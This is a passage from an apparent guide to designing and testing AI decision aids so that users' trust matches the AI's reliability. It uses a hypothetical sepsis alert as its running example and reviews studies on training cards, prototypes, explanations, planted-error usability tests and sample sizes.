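The card shouldn't say that such answers are wrong half the time. In this example, 88 of the 200 patients had sepsis, a far higher share than on an ordinary ward, where most patients with a "no" don't have it. The rule also needs an instruction to examine the patient. A nurse who rejected every "no" for a patient on a beta-blocker would catch 10 errors in these cases but also throw out 10 right answers. Examining the patient would give her a chance to find out whether the answer was right.

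### Linja's experiments

Linja tested the method in three more experiments with the digit program. The results of all four experiments follow, with the share of the program's answers that students predicted correctly in each.

| Experiment | Students | No training | Examples only | Card only | Practice only | Card and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | – | 51–56% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 51 | 65% | 69% | – | 73% | 73% |
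| 3 | 45 | 73% | 81% | – | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 46 | 74% | – | 85% | 88% | 91% |

Rules worked better than examples in both experiments that compared them. In the first, students who saw only the program's successes scored 51%, and those who saw only its errors scored 56%. The difference is small, but it is a reason to be wary of product demonstrations, which usually show only successes.

The benefit of the card is less clear. Adding it to practice made no difference in the second experiment and raised scores by five points in the third. In the fourth, the gain was three points and not statistically significant. Students who only practiced still learned the rules, because the feedback explained them. So a hospital with half an hour for training should probably spend most of it on practice cases.

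Scores in the last two experiments were high partly because Linja had removed ambiguous digits, so that exactly one rule applied to each remaining digit. Even students with no training scored 73% or 74%, up from 65%. With patients, more than one rule can apply. Someone might take a beta-blocker and also have had his pulse taken just after a walk, in which case one rule casts doubt on a "no" and the other on a "yes".

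For a fifth experiment, Linja chose Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. The rules came from 273 statements in drivers' social media posts about a test version released in October 2021. One rule was that on a residential road without painted lines, the car would probably drive down the middle. Nobody knew how often this happened, so the cards used traffic-light colors to show how likely or dangerous each problem was.

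Each of 47 students learned two of four rules, then watched video clips that froze at a critical moment and wrote down what they thought the car would do next. Their scores were 30% higher on the rules they had learned than on the others. Linja compared the training only with no training, so a good leaflet might have worked just as well.

The experiment didn't measure reliance, because students were instructed to write what the car would do, "not what you as the driver in control of the vehicle would do". Someone could correctly predict that the car would drift into the middle of the road and still take the wheel too late.

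Students' average trust rating fell from 3.07 before the training to 2.70 after the test. They may have trusted the car too much at first and become better calibrated, but this is uncertain because nobody had established how much trust the car deserved. The rules mostly described failures, which would probably lower trust in any system. Some students were also surprised to be tested on rules they hadn't learned, which may have made them less confident in general. Trust ratings had no statistically significant relationship with test scores.

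### What clinicians say about their own trust

Experiments like these show whether people can predict an AI's behavior, but not how they come to trust it at work. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) studied this by interviewing five of the nine psychologists who screened patients for an online clinic in Denmark. The model used patients' questionnaires to predict whether a patient needed treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The psychologists thought aloud as they tried it on four invented patients. For each of the four treatments, the screen showed the predicted probability, the uncertainty of that prediction, and which answers counted for and against the treatment.

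Kelly and colleagues describe four stages in how trust formed.

1. **Anticipated utility.** The psychologists hoped the model would save time and reduce bias. Four of the five had already tried generative AI in their private lives.
2. **Sense-making.** They compared the model's reasons with their own. One patient had low scores on every questionnaire, and the model's explanation pointed to an answer, "has phobia", that several of them had overlooked.
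3. **Appraisal.** They considered how uncertain the model was and what information it lacked. All five were concerned that it couldn't use what patients had written in their own words.
4. **Deciding to rely.** They were willing to let it send clear cases on to an interview, but not to let it turn patients away or make a diagnosis.

Kelly and colleagues think these stages emerged naturally as the psychologists explored the model. That may be so, but the interviews followed a similar order, starting with attitudes to AI, then covering the screen and the explanations, and ending with trust, so different questions might have produced different stages.

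One psychologist said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me." Agreement was weak evidence of accuracy, because the researchers had trained the model on treatment choices made by the clinic's psychologists. If those psychologists tended to overlook a certain kind of patient, the model would probably have learned to do the same, and the agreement would have made both look right. The psychologists saw no figures on the model's accuracy, and several said they would want them before using it.

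For *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) held a focus group with eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had just used an AI scribe for the first time, and another with the four people who had played their patients. Some psychiatrists had worried about whether the scribe was recording everything. At least one found a note containing an invented observation that the patient's mood was "euphoric".

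The psychiatrists were already forming mental models of the scribe. One realized that it could only hear the consultation, and began describing what the patient was doing: "I can see that you're fidgeting." This belongs in the matrix under how to make the system work. Another thought the scribe's mistakes were good, because people would rely on it too much if it didn't make any.

They were also sometimes impressed by wording they should have checked. One doctor had asked a patient about hearing voices, and was pleased that the note said the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". Bokhari and colleagues point out that rewording a conversation in clinical terms like this can give the impression that a doctor assessed a symptom more formally than they did, or assessed it when they had not.

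These accounts don't show whether users' trust matched the AI's reliability. The psychiatrists could report only the errors they noticed, and counting the ones they missed would require comparing the finished notes with the recordings. They also always used the scribe in their second round of consultations, so some of the improvement they described may have come from practice. The simulation rooms were also quieter than a clinic. A Danish psychologist who says she would review an uncertain case may not do so with 30 patients waiting. Interviews like these are most useful for finding beliefs that the team can then test.

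### When better beliefs don't change decisions

People can pass a test on an AI's weaknesses and still rely on it as before, much as students in a study by Jones and colleagues kept siding with an assistant they had rated as less accurate. Conversely, *Measures for explainable AI* cites research in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

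*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) is a more direct test. People learned rules about where an AI was reliable and then worked with it. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark for language models, they scored about 75% with or without the training. In one set of the study's figures, reliance on the AI was 40.0% without the training and 40.6% with it, a difference well within the margin of error.

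The researchers suggest that the training didn't help on MMLU because the AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, and because its explanations already gave some clues about when it was unsure. The training did raise accuracy in a task with road images, where people and the AI were each right about 79% of the time. This makes sense, because someone who learns that an AI is weak at chemistry can't do much about it unless they know some chemistry. Similarly, the beta-blocker rule will help a nurse who can recognize early sepsis by examining the patient. A new nurse may need a different instruction, such as to ask a senior colleague to look.

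Training can also go out of date. If the hospital updates the alert to account for beta-blockers, nurses who learned the old rule may keep doubting answers that have become reliable. Linja suggests giving experienced users a new card that explains both the old and new behavior, since they have to unlearn the old rule. The hospital should put a date and software version on every card, and run the new version on the past cases before deciding which rules to keep.

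Even a correct rule is easy to forget at four in the morning. If the nurse has to remember that the alert ignores the drug chart, look up the patient's drugs and work out what they mean for the answer, she may skip all three steps. The on-screen reminder the designers were already considering, such as "takes a beta-blocker: pulse may be misleading", would save her those steps. The team can build it to find out whether nurses notice the message and still accept the alert's correct answers.

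## Building prototypes and revising them

On the ward, a nurse might see the reminder "takes a beta-blocker: pulse may be misleading" too late, or get used to clicking it away. For each finding like this, designers have to decide what to display, when, in what form, and what the user must do before accepting the output. They test one set of choices in a prototype, then change the ones that don't work.

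### From a finding to a design choice

Suppose the sepsis team starts with a pop-up box that appears whenever the alert gives a "no" for a patient on a beta-blocker. The nurse has to tick "I have considered this" to close it. Six nurses each try it on ten past cases. In four of the ten, the patient takes a beta-blocker and the alert gave a "no", and two of those four answers were wrong. For each patient, a researcher has a card, written with help from experienced nurses, that describes how the patient looks and feels. The researcher reads from it only if the nurse asks.

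The nurses tick the box all 24 times but ask about the patient only 7 times, and they catch 4 of the 12 wrong answers. Two explain that on the ward they would already be at the computer at the far end of the corridor and wouldn't walk back for a pop-up. The team changes all four answers.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| **What to display** | "Takes a beta-blocker: pulse may be misleading" | "Beta-blocker: check hands and capillary refill" |
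| **When** | With the "no", after the nurse has typed in the readings | Before the nurse goes to the bedside |
| **In what form** | A pop-up box | A line on the printed list of patients due for readings |
| **What the nurse must do** | Tick a box | Enter the capillary refill time before the alert shows its answer |

Six other nurses try the revised version. They ask about the patient 22 times out of 24 and catch 9 of the 12 wrong answers. They also call a doctor for 3 of the 12 patients for whom "no" was the right answer, compared with 1 before. That is probably a good trade, since an unnecessary visit takes a doctor a few minutes and a missed case of sepsis can be fatal.

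However, the revision leads two nurses to assume wrongly that the alert uses the refill time, because they typed it in with the other readings. The team adds the label "not used by the alert" beside the box, and will need another round to find out whether nurses read it.

### Kinds of prototype

The team used recorded outputs from the real alert. Simpler prototypes are useful earlier, but they reveal less about trust.

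| Prototype | What it can show about trust | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Paper sketch | Whether people understand the wording, and what they think the AI knows | How they behave when an output is wrong |
| Clickable mock-up | Whether they notice a warning, and what they look at before deciding | Any error that the designer didn't write into it |
| Wizard of Oz (a hidden person plays the AI) | How they respond to an AI that seems to react to them | The real model's pattern of errors |
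| Replay of recorded outputs | Over-reliance and under-reliance on the model's real outputs | Delays, interruptions and late readings |
| Live model | Reliance in working conditions | Rare errors, and often the right answer until much later |

A live model can also harm real patients, so it should come last, with staff continuing their usual checks.

A mock-up that is always right can't reveal over-reliance. If all 20 of its answers are correct, a nurse who checks each one and a nurse who checks none both score 20 out of 20. Participants also learn that checking is a waste of time. Dratsch and colleagues used this effect deliberately when they began their mammogram experiment with ten correct suggestions. Designers often create the same effect by accident. According to *fAIlureNotes* (2023), AI product teams often skip early prototype tests or concentrate on a "golden path" on which the AI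 doesn't fail.

The Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the system, has a similar weakness. Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, cite a review which found that only 3.7% of such studies of human-robot interaction included deliberate errors. They built a tool to help the hidden person make mistakes, and tried it with ten design students who had all worked with machine learning. The students acted as a smart kitchen counter that recognizes ingredients. They watched a video of 12 ingredients twice and chose between the right label and four kinds of error, aiming for 50% accuracy the first time and 70% the second.

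On average, the students reached 59% and 69% accuracy. Their error rate was therefore roughly right, at least at the higher target, but they made the wrong kinds of errors. They preferred errors that a person might make, such as mistaking salt for sugar, and hardly ever chose an unrelated label. They mislabeled coconut oil 85% of the time, compared with 32% for the other ingredients, apparently because some students didn't know what it looked like. They also gave higher confidence scores to right answers than to wrong ones, whereas a real model can give a wrong answer a very high score.

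If a simulated AI makes understandable errors and shows low confidence when it makes them, users would learn to expect this pattern. The prototype would then seem to support well-calibrated trust, but the real product might not. Designers can reduce this problem by listing errors from the real model, or a similar one, and having the computer pick from the list at random.

### Why AI is hard to prototype

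Designers can't mock up every answer a language model might give, the way they can draw every screen of a booking form. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prepared an AI to comment on people's investment plans. They collected written plans from ten people and used them to revise the model's instructions, which included not recommending particular funds. The model still occasionally recommended one, a problem that a mock-up with a few well-chosen comments would not have revealed.

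With generative AI, it can also be unclear which outputs count as errors. *Prototyping with Prompts* (2024) notes that it is hard to set good benchmarks for the correct behavior of large language models. If two doctors disagree about whether an AI's summary of a patient's history leaves out something important, the team can't put the summary in the four-way table until someone settles the question.

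Other errors are obvious once they happen, but nobody thought of them beforehand. *Towards A Process Model for Co-Creating AI Experiences* (2021) describes a workshop meant to find more of them early. Designers spend about 30 minutes drawing the interface without placeholder text or images, while an AI specialist fills in a card for each AI function with its inputs, outputs and training data. The group then spends about 15 minutes listing possible errors. These include "context errors", in which the system works as intended but does something the user didn't expect, so the user sees it as a mistake. For example, a "no" based on the 10:00 readings could look like a mistake to a nurse who has just taken the 14:00 readings. The workshop takes little time and is worth running, but the group can only list errors that someone in it can imagine.

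The model may also change during the project, which can make prototype results outdated, as it does training cards. The team should therefore store the software version with every recorded output.

The best remedy for these problems is to fill the prototype with a sample of the model's real outputs, including errors at their real rate. *PromptInfuser* (2023) describes design tools that put real outputs straight into the interface a designer is drawing. The sepsis team can do the same by hand. Its 200 past cases include 64 correct "yes" answers, 16 false alarms, 96 correct "no" answers and 24 missed cases. A prototype with 50 cases should therefore have 16, 4, 24 and 6 of these, in the same order. The team should draw the cases at random within each group, because people who pick cases themselves tend to choose memorable errors, which are probably easier to catch.

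Even this sample isn't fully realistic, because sepsis is much rarer on a ward. Nurses there see long runs of correct "no" answers and may stop paying attention. A one-hour session can't reproduce that. Designers may also need to include extra errors of one kind to study a single feature, as the team did with the beta-blocker patients.

### One explanation, before and after revision

*Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) compared an explanation prototype before and after its developers revised it. The prototype showed two AI programs playing a form of tic-tac-toe on a board of nine columns and four rows, with charts of how one program scored each square.

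The developers reviewed the prototype with GenderMag, a method for finding features that suit some ways of solving problems better than others. They went through each step as a fictional user called Abi, who avoids risk, has little confidence with computers and likes to gather a lot of information before acting. These traits are more common among women, though many men share them. After about five hours of finding problems and eight of discussing solutions, the developers proposed 15 fixes, and the researchers built 13. One added the exact chances of winning, losing and drawing for each square, and another added a list of the program's top five moves.

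Sixty-nine people who had never taken an AI course watched three games, 34 with the original version and 35 with the revised one. They predicted the program's moves and described how it behaved. The researchers scored these descriptions with a marking scheme based on the views of the program's creator. The average score was 109 with the original version and 129 with the revised one.

That difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which assumes the revision couldn't have made things worse. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The evidence is somewhat stronger for women, whose average rose from 99 to 128 (p = 0.03, two-sided). Men's scores also tended to be higher with the revision, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

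The revision didn't improve people's predictions. Their average error was 0.113 with the original and 0.126 with the revision, so it may even have been slightly worse. The top-five list seems to have been partly responsible, because it showed the best squares as of the program's previous move. When the game had changed little since then, the list helped. Before one move, only 3 of 35 people with the list chose a tempting wrong square, compared with 9 of 34 without it. But before another move, the right square wasn't on the list, and only 8 of 35 people with the list predicted it, compared with 20 of 34 without it.

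The list was accurate when it was made, but it was out of date. The developers could try graying it out as soon as the opponent moves. It is unclear whether that would help people rely on the AI appropriately, because these participants only watched the AI play and never had to decide whether to follow it.

### Explanations, confidence scores and forced reflection

An explanation that helps with one task may be useless for another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. Two used picture puzzles, and the third used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

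In the first, 27 students answered each picture puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

In the second experiment, 100 students each attempted ten picture puzzles. The researchers chose puzzles on which the AI's unaltered answers were right six times out of ten. Students who worked alone got 24.6% right. The groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the differences between those groups were small enough to be due to chance. Students who saw an explanation written by a language model corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, and those who saw the probability of each option corrected 37.5%.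 That difference was not quite statistically significant. The two groups also saw answers from different models, so the AI errors shown to one group may have been easier to spot.

In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten logic questions each, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final accuracy |
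|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations were clearly the best here, and the group that saw them was the only one to beat the AI's own 60%. Even so, its members failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. They also note that the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the logic questions, so the probabilities were little help in finding errors. The experiments differed in too many ways to show which of these two factors mattered more. The sepsis team should check whether the alert's confidence scores are lower when it is wrong before spending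 time on how to display them.

Some designs try to make people think harder instead of giving them more information. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six designs for diabetes meal planning, with 18 people using each. Two showed explanations, one as text and the other as pictures. The other four showed the AI's confidence, asked people to enter their own, had the AI ask questions about its suggestion, or charted how well the person and the AI had done so far. Everyone answered 20 questions, first alone and then with the AI.

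People sometimes relied on the AI too much and sometimes too little. In 203 decisions, they were right at first and the AI was wrong, and they gave up the right answer in 94. In another 481, they were wrong at first and the AI was right, and they accepted the correction in 200. Relative self-reliance, the share of right answers they kept, was therefore 0.54, and relative AI reliance, the share of corrections they accepted, was 0.42.

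The paper's abstract and results section differ on which designs raised accuracy, but both list showing the AI's confidence among them. Entering one's own confidence and answering the AI's questions brought no measurable improvement. With 18 people per design, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Hamid and colleagues add that in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, making people commit to an answer first reduced over-reliance but didn't improve their decisions overall. People who think harder may reject more of the AI's good advice along with the bad, as some nurses did with the refill box.

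### An AI that comments instead of recommending

Reicherts and colleagues tried a different kind of forced reflection, in which people had to write down a plan before the AI helped. They asked 21 people, most of whom had invested in exchange-traded funds, to manage a portfolio for a fictional, cautious 40-year-old. Everyone used two assistants built on the same language model. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy or sell when people clicked a button. With ExtendAI, people wrote what they intended to do and why, and the model inserted comments into their text about issues such as risk and overlap between funds.

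| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Trusted the assistant | 71% | 76% |
| Said it gave new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Trades the AI may have influenced | 45% | 23% |

The figures in the last row measure different things, since one counts trades that matched a recommendation and the other counts trades that weren't in the person's original plan. Someone might have made a recommended trade anyway, so 45% may be too high. The researchers ran no significance tests, and with 21 people, the difference in trust amounts to one person. ExtendAI users spread their money slightly better across countries, and RecommendAI users slightly better across industries. Participants were evenly split on which assistant they preferred.

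Because there is no single right portfolio, the study can't show whether either assistant helped people reject bad advice. ExtendAI does record what people thought before they saw any advice, which many measures of reliance require. But writing the plan took more than eight minutes on average. That might suit a doctor deciding over several days whether a patient needs antibiotics, but a nurse with thirty seconds to deal with an alert couldn't use it.

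### A method for choosing features: C-XAI

With so many possible features, teams may just pick the ones they know. In *C-XAI*, a doctoral thesis at Bournemouth University, Mohammad Naiseh (2021) proposed a more systematic way to choose. In earlier studies for the thesis, medical staff often skipped an AI's explanations or misapplied them. The method has four phases and is meant to predict how users might skip or misapply a particular explanation, and to help designers prevent this.

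1. **Identification.** The team recruits users and specialists, lists the tasks in which the AI makes recommendations, and asks users what they need explained.
2. **Assessment.** An AI expert fills in forms about the explanation technique, for example on how complex its output is. Psychologists and medical experts then use the forms to list ways in which users might skip or misapply the explanation.
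3. **Selection and implementation.** Designers choose a principle to counter each risk and build a prototype.
4. **Evaluation.** Users try the prototype, and the team revises it.

The thesis offers five principles for the third phase.

| Risk | Principle | Possible technique |
|---|---|---|
| Users aren't interested in the explanation | Engagement | Mention that other experts have used it |
| They stop reading because it looks familiar | Challenging habits | Show the explanation before the recommendation |
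| They find it too complex | Attention guidance | Highlight the main points and fold away the details |
| They rush, or look only for support for their own view | Friction | Add a step or a delay |
| They misinterpret it | Training and learning | Provide a tutorial |

Some of these techniques can backfire. Naiseh warns that people who feel forced to slow down may reject the explanations altogether, and that a message about what other users do could lead people to follow the recommendation instead of reading the explanation.

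Six experts in fields such as machine learning and psychology first reviewed the forms. Five of them asked for more examples of how an explanation's properties could lead to mistakes, and five thought the suggested measures were incomplete. After revising the method, Naiseh watched 14 people, including doctors, pharmacists, designers and psychologists, take part in two online design sessions for a tool that checks whether a prescription suits a patient. The company behind the tool had already done the identification phase.

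The tool used LIME, which estimates how much each piece of patient data contributed to one recommendation. The AI expert noted that such an explanation applies only to that recommendation. A doctor who saw that age mattered a great deal in one case might wrongly expect it to matter as much in the next. To prevent this, the designers added an introduction on how to read the explanations, which users had to complete before using the tool.

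Three people with experience of similar tools then tried the prototype on ten prescriptions. They didn't want to spend time on the introduction, so the designers moved it to a separate view that users could open when they wanted. This made the tool more pleasant to use but may have weakened the protection against misreading, because people who misread an explanation usually don't know they need help. The design was finished after two rounds.

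The participants found C-XAI useful and said it drew their attention to users' mistakes. Their feedback is about the design process and doesn't show that the resulting interface improved anyone's reliance. The designers recorded how often the three users followed the AI and decided correctly, but the thesis reports neither these figures nor a comparison with an interface designed without the method. One participant said, "we still cannot assure that these designs would work in real-world scenarios." Naiseh likewise writes that the method doesn't guarantee better calibration. It is best used as a checklist of possible problems, and teams should still measure whether their solutions work.

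### When to stop revising

A team can always find something else to improve, so it should decide before the first round what would be good enough. For the sepsis alert, the team might agree to stop once two rounds in a row, each with new nurses, reveal no serious new problem and both over-reliance and under-reliance on replayed cases are below agreed limits. If several different designs fail to help nurses catch the same kind of error, the team should also stop and work on the model instead.

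Repeated rounds of testing can fit a design too closely to the people who helped with it. If the same six friendly nurses return each round, they learn the cases, the researchers' interests and the meaning of every label. By the fifth round, they may understand a screen that would confuse a temporary nurse on her first night shift. Recruiting new participants for each round makes this less likely, particularly if they include people who dislike the alert or rarely volunteer.

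A version can also score well by luck. Suppose the team tries five versions, each on 12 wrong answers, and nurses catch half of the errors on average with every version. The chance that a particular version scores 9 or more out of 12 is about 7%, but the chance that at least one of the five does is about 32%. If the team keeps the best version and reports its score, it will probably overstate how good the design is. The beta-blocker rule may likewise be less reliable in other cases, because the team found it by searching through its own 200. The team therefore needs new cases for the final test, as well as new nurses.

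Repeated rounds can also make a product more likeable without improving calibration. Users complain about delays and compulsory steps, so designers remove them, but users rarely complain about wrong answers they didn't notice. After several rounds, the product may be quick and attractive but lack the delays and steps that helped users catch errors. To guard against this, the team can replay the same mix of right and wrong outputs in every round and compare sensitivity as well as comments, although only a large change will stand out in such small groups. If nurses like the fourth version best but catch fewer errors with it than with the third, the team should go back to the third and find out which change caused the drop.

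## Testing whether users catch the AI's errors

A nurse who accepts every sepsis alert would probably do very well in an ordinary usability test. Testers usually report how many tasks users completed, how long they took and how satisfied they were, and also note where users hesitate or go wrong. If the task is "read the alert for the patient in bed 4 and record what you will do", the nurse finishes in seconds and likes how simple the software is.

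Suppose two nurses each see 20 patients, and the alert is wrong about four of them.

| | Nurse who accepts every answer | Nurse who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average time per patient | 40 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 6.5 | 5 |
| Wrong answers caught | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

None of the three usual measures would show that the first nurse missed all four errors, and she would score well on two of them. Her satisfaction is sincere because she doesn't know that anything went wrong. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, notes in its general guidance on human factors that people may make several errors in a test without noticing any, and so have no complaints. It accepts time as a measure of success only when speed matters clinically, as with a defibrillator.

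Scoring the nurses' decisions would help, since the first nurse would get only 16 of 20 right, but this works only when some of the alert's answers are wrong. Testers therefore need planted errors, which are wrong outputs added to the test on purpose to see whether users catch them.

Teams can plant errors in both main kinds of usability test. They run small formative tests during design to find problems, and a validation test at the end to show that intended users can use the finished system safely.

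### Planting the errors

The sepsis team has chosen the version in which nurses enter the capillary refill time before they see the alert's answer. For the final test, the team recruits 15 ward nurses who have never seen a prototype and runs the alert on a new set of past patients. The planted errors are mistakes the alert made on these patients, so they are the kinds of errors the model makes.

Each nurse sees 20 patients. The alert is wrong about four of them, which matches its 80% accuracy on the earlier cases. The errors differ in how easy they are to see.

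| | Visible on the screen | Visible only at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong "no"** | The readings are five hours old, and the screen shows their time | The patient is confused and has cold hands |
| **Wrong "yes"** | Someone has typed a pulse of 180 between two readings of 80 | The patient had just climbed the stairs, and a second pulse reading is normal |

The test couldn't distinguish a good screen from a bad one if all four errors were so glaring that almost everyone caught them, or so subtle that almost nobody did. A few experienced nurses who aren't taking part should therefore try the cases first. If they can't find an error even when they know there is one, missing it in the test would be weak evidence of over-reliance. The team should replace that error in the test and record it as a risk that staff can't be expected to control.

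Some of the AI's correct answers should also look odd, such as a "no" for an anxious patient with a fast pulse. Otherwise, a nurse could catch every error just by rejecting anything strange.

### Running the test

1. Each nurse gets the same training that ward staff will get, followed by a break. The FDA recommends a gap because people forget some of what they learn, and considers an hour enough in some cases.
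2. The researcher says that the alert can be wrong, as the training did, and asks the nurse to treat the patients as she would on the ward. The researcher doesn't say how many answers are wrong.
3. The nurse sees the patients one at a time in a mock ward, with a mannequin in the bed and a computer down the corridor. A researcher describes how each patient looks and feels if she examines them.
4. Eight of the 15 nurses say what they would do before they see the alert's answer. The other seven see the answer first, as they would on the ward, because committing to an answer can itself reduce over-reliance.
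5. Once the answer appears, the researchers record how the nurse checks it. She might look at the time of the readings, open the drug chart, examine the patient or repeat the pulse.
6. The nurse acts on her decision by phoning a doctor or moving on to the next patient.
7. The researcher interviews her about what happened.

The FDA recommends that tests include any conditions that could affect how people use a device, such as dim lighting, several alarms at once and distractions. These conditions are important here because people become complacent mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. A test in a mock ward should therefore include interruptions, such as a ringing phone and another patient asking for water.

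In the interview, the researcher starts with open questions such as "Was anything confusing?" and then goes through each error the nurse followed, asking how she reached her decision. The researcher reveals which answers were wrong only after these questions, because a nurse who hears sooner may persuade herself that she had suspected it all along. She still needs to hear before she leaves, or she might go back to work believing that a confused patient with cold hands is fine.

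The interview is valuable because nurses can follow the same wrong "no" for different reasons. One didn't see that the readings were old. Another thought the alert took the refill time into account. A third had doubts but didn't want to wake the consultant. A clearer screen might help the first nurse, better training the second, and a change in ward policy the third.

Sometimes people know about a risk and take it anyway. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, people testing a blood glucose meter read the warning to disinfect their finger but didn't do it, explaining, "that's just not how I do it." The FDA would accept the remaining risk, because a redesign probably wouldn't help and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk. The designers of an AI alert shouldn't reach that conclusion too quickly, because moving a check earlier in the work, as the sepsis team did with capillary refill, may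 succeed where a warning failed.

### Reading the results

With 15 nurses and four planted errors each, the test gives 60 chances to follow a wrong answer. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Errors shown | Followed without checking | Followed after checking | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible on the screen | 30 | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| Visible only at the bedside | 30 | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| **Total** | 60 | 11 | 7 | 42 |

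The nurses followed 18 of the 60 wrong answers, so over-reliance is 30%. They also rejected 36 of the 240 right answers, so under-reliance is 15%.

In 11 of the 18 cases, the nurse didn't check, so a better explanation of how to interpret cold hands wouldn't have helped. The designers would need to make checking quicker or harder to skip. In the other seven, the nurse checked and still followed the alert. She may not have known what the signs meant, or may have trusted the software more than what she saw. If she was one of the eight who gave a first answer, the team can see whether the alert changed her mind.

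Counting how often users check the AI also helps identify high catch rates that wouldn't last in practice. A nurse who spends five minutes examining every patient will catch most errors, but on a real ward she would soon have to stop. Ideally, nurses check more often when the alert is wrong than when it is right.

### How many users it takes to find a problem

Many designers test with five users. The usual justification is a formula for the probability that at least one person in a test runs into a given problem:

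probability of finding the problem = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem affects a share p of users, each person in a test has a 1 − p chance of avoiding it. The chance that all n people avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one encounters it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer reported in 1993 that a typical problem affected 31% of users. A test with five users would therefore have an 84% chance of revealing such a problem, since 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84.

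Rarer problems are much harder to find.

| Share of users affected | 5 users | 15 users | 30 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

If 5% of nurses misread "readings overdue" as meaning that the patient is stable, about 20 nurses in a hospital with 400 would make this mistake. A five-person test would probably miss the problem, and a 15-person test would have a 54% chance of revealing it. The team would need to test 45 nurses for a 90% chance.

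The FDA points out that such formulas depend on assumptions that don't hold in practice: that p is known and the same for everyone, and that running into one problem doesn't affect the chance of running into another. If only temporary staff misread the message, a team that tests only permanent staff won't find the problem, however many people it recruits.

The FDA relies on an experiment by Laura Faulkner to decide how many users a test needs. Faulkner had 60 people of varying experience use the same software, then drew random groups of different sizes from the results, 100 of each size. Groups of five found 86% of the known problems on average, but the worst group found only 55%. Groups of 15 found 97% on average and at least 90%. The experiment covered only one piece of software, and its problems were mostly common ones. Fifteen people may find a smaller share of the problems in an AI system,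 particularly if the most dangerous ones appear only when the AI makes an unusual mistake.

A test without failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. If all 15 nurses read the message correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% (the one-sided 95% upper bound), because a problem that affects 18% of nurses has about a 5% chance of affecting none of the 15 (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that fewer than 5% of nurses misread the message, the team would need to test 59 nurses with no failures.

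### How precisely a test measures over-reliance

Finding a problem takes one person who runs into it, but measuring over-reliance takes enough trials to estimate a rate. If the 60 trials were independent, the 95% margin of error around the 30% would be

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 60) = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

The 60 trials are probably not independent, because each nurse contributes four. A nurse who follows one wrong answer is more likely than her colleagues to follow the next. If the correlation between two answers from the same nurse is 0.3, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9. The 60 trials then provide as much information as about 32 independent ones, and the margin of error is 16 percentage points.

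The size of the margin could change the decision. Suppose the hospital had agreed to accept the design only if it could rule out over-reliance above 45%. The alert would pass with a margin of 12 points, which puts the upper limit at 42%, but fail with a margin of 16 points, which raises the limit to 46%.

Recruiting more nurses improves precision more than planting more errors does.

| Nurses | Planted errors each | Trials | Margin of error, if the correlation is 0.3 |
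|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 60 | ±16 points |
| 15 | 8 | 120 | ±14 points |
| 30 | 4 | 120 | ±11 points |
| 60 | 4 | 240 | ±8 points |

Comparing two designs is harder still, because both rates are uncertain. If a separate group of 15 nurses tests each design, a drop in over-reliance from 60% to 30% would exceed the margin of error on the difference, which is about 23 points, but a drop from 30% to 20% would fall within its margin of about 21 points. The comparison between the eight nurses who gave a first answer and the seven who didn't is even less precise, so the team should treat even a very large gap as only a warning sign.

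These margins account for chance differences between nurses but not between errors. If every nurse sees the same four wrong answers, the result applies only to those four, and a different four might have given 15% or 50%. For each nurse, the team should therefore draw errors of each of the four kinds at random from a larger pool.

### How far evaluators disagree

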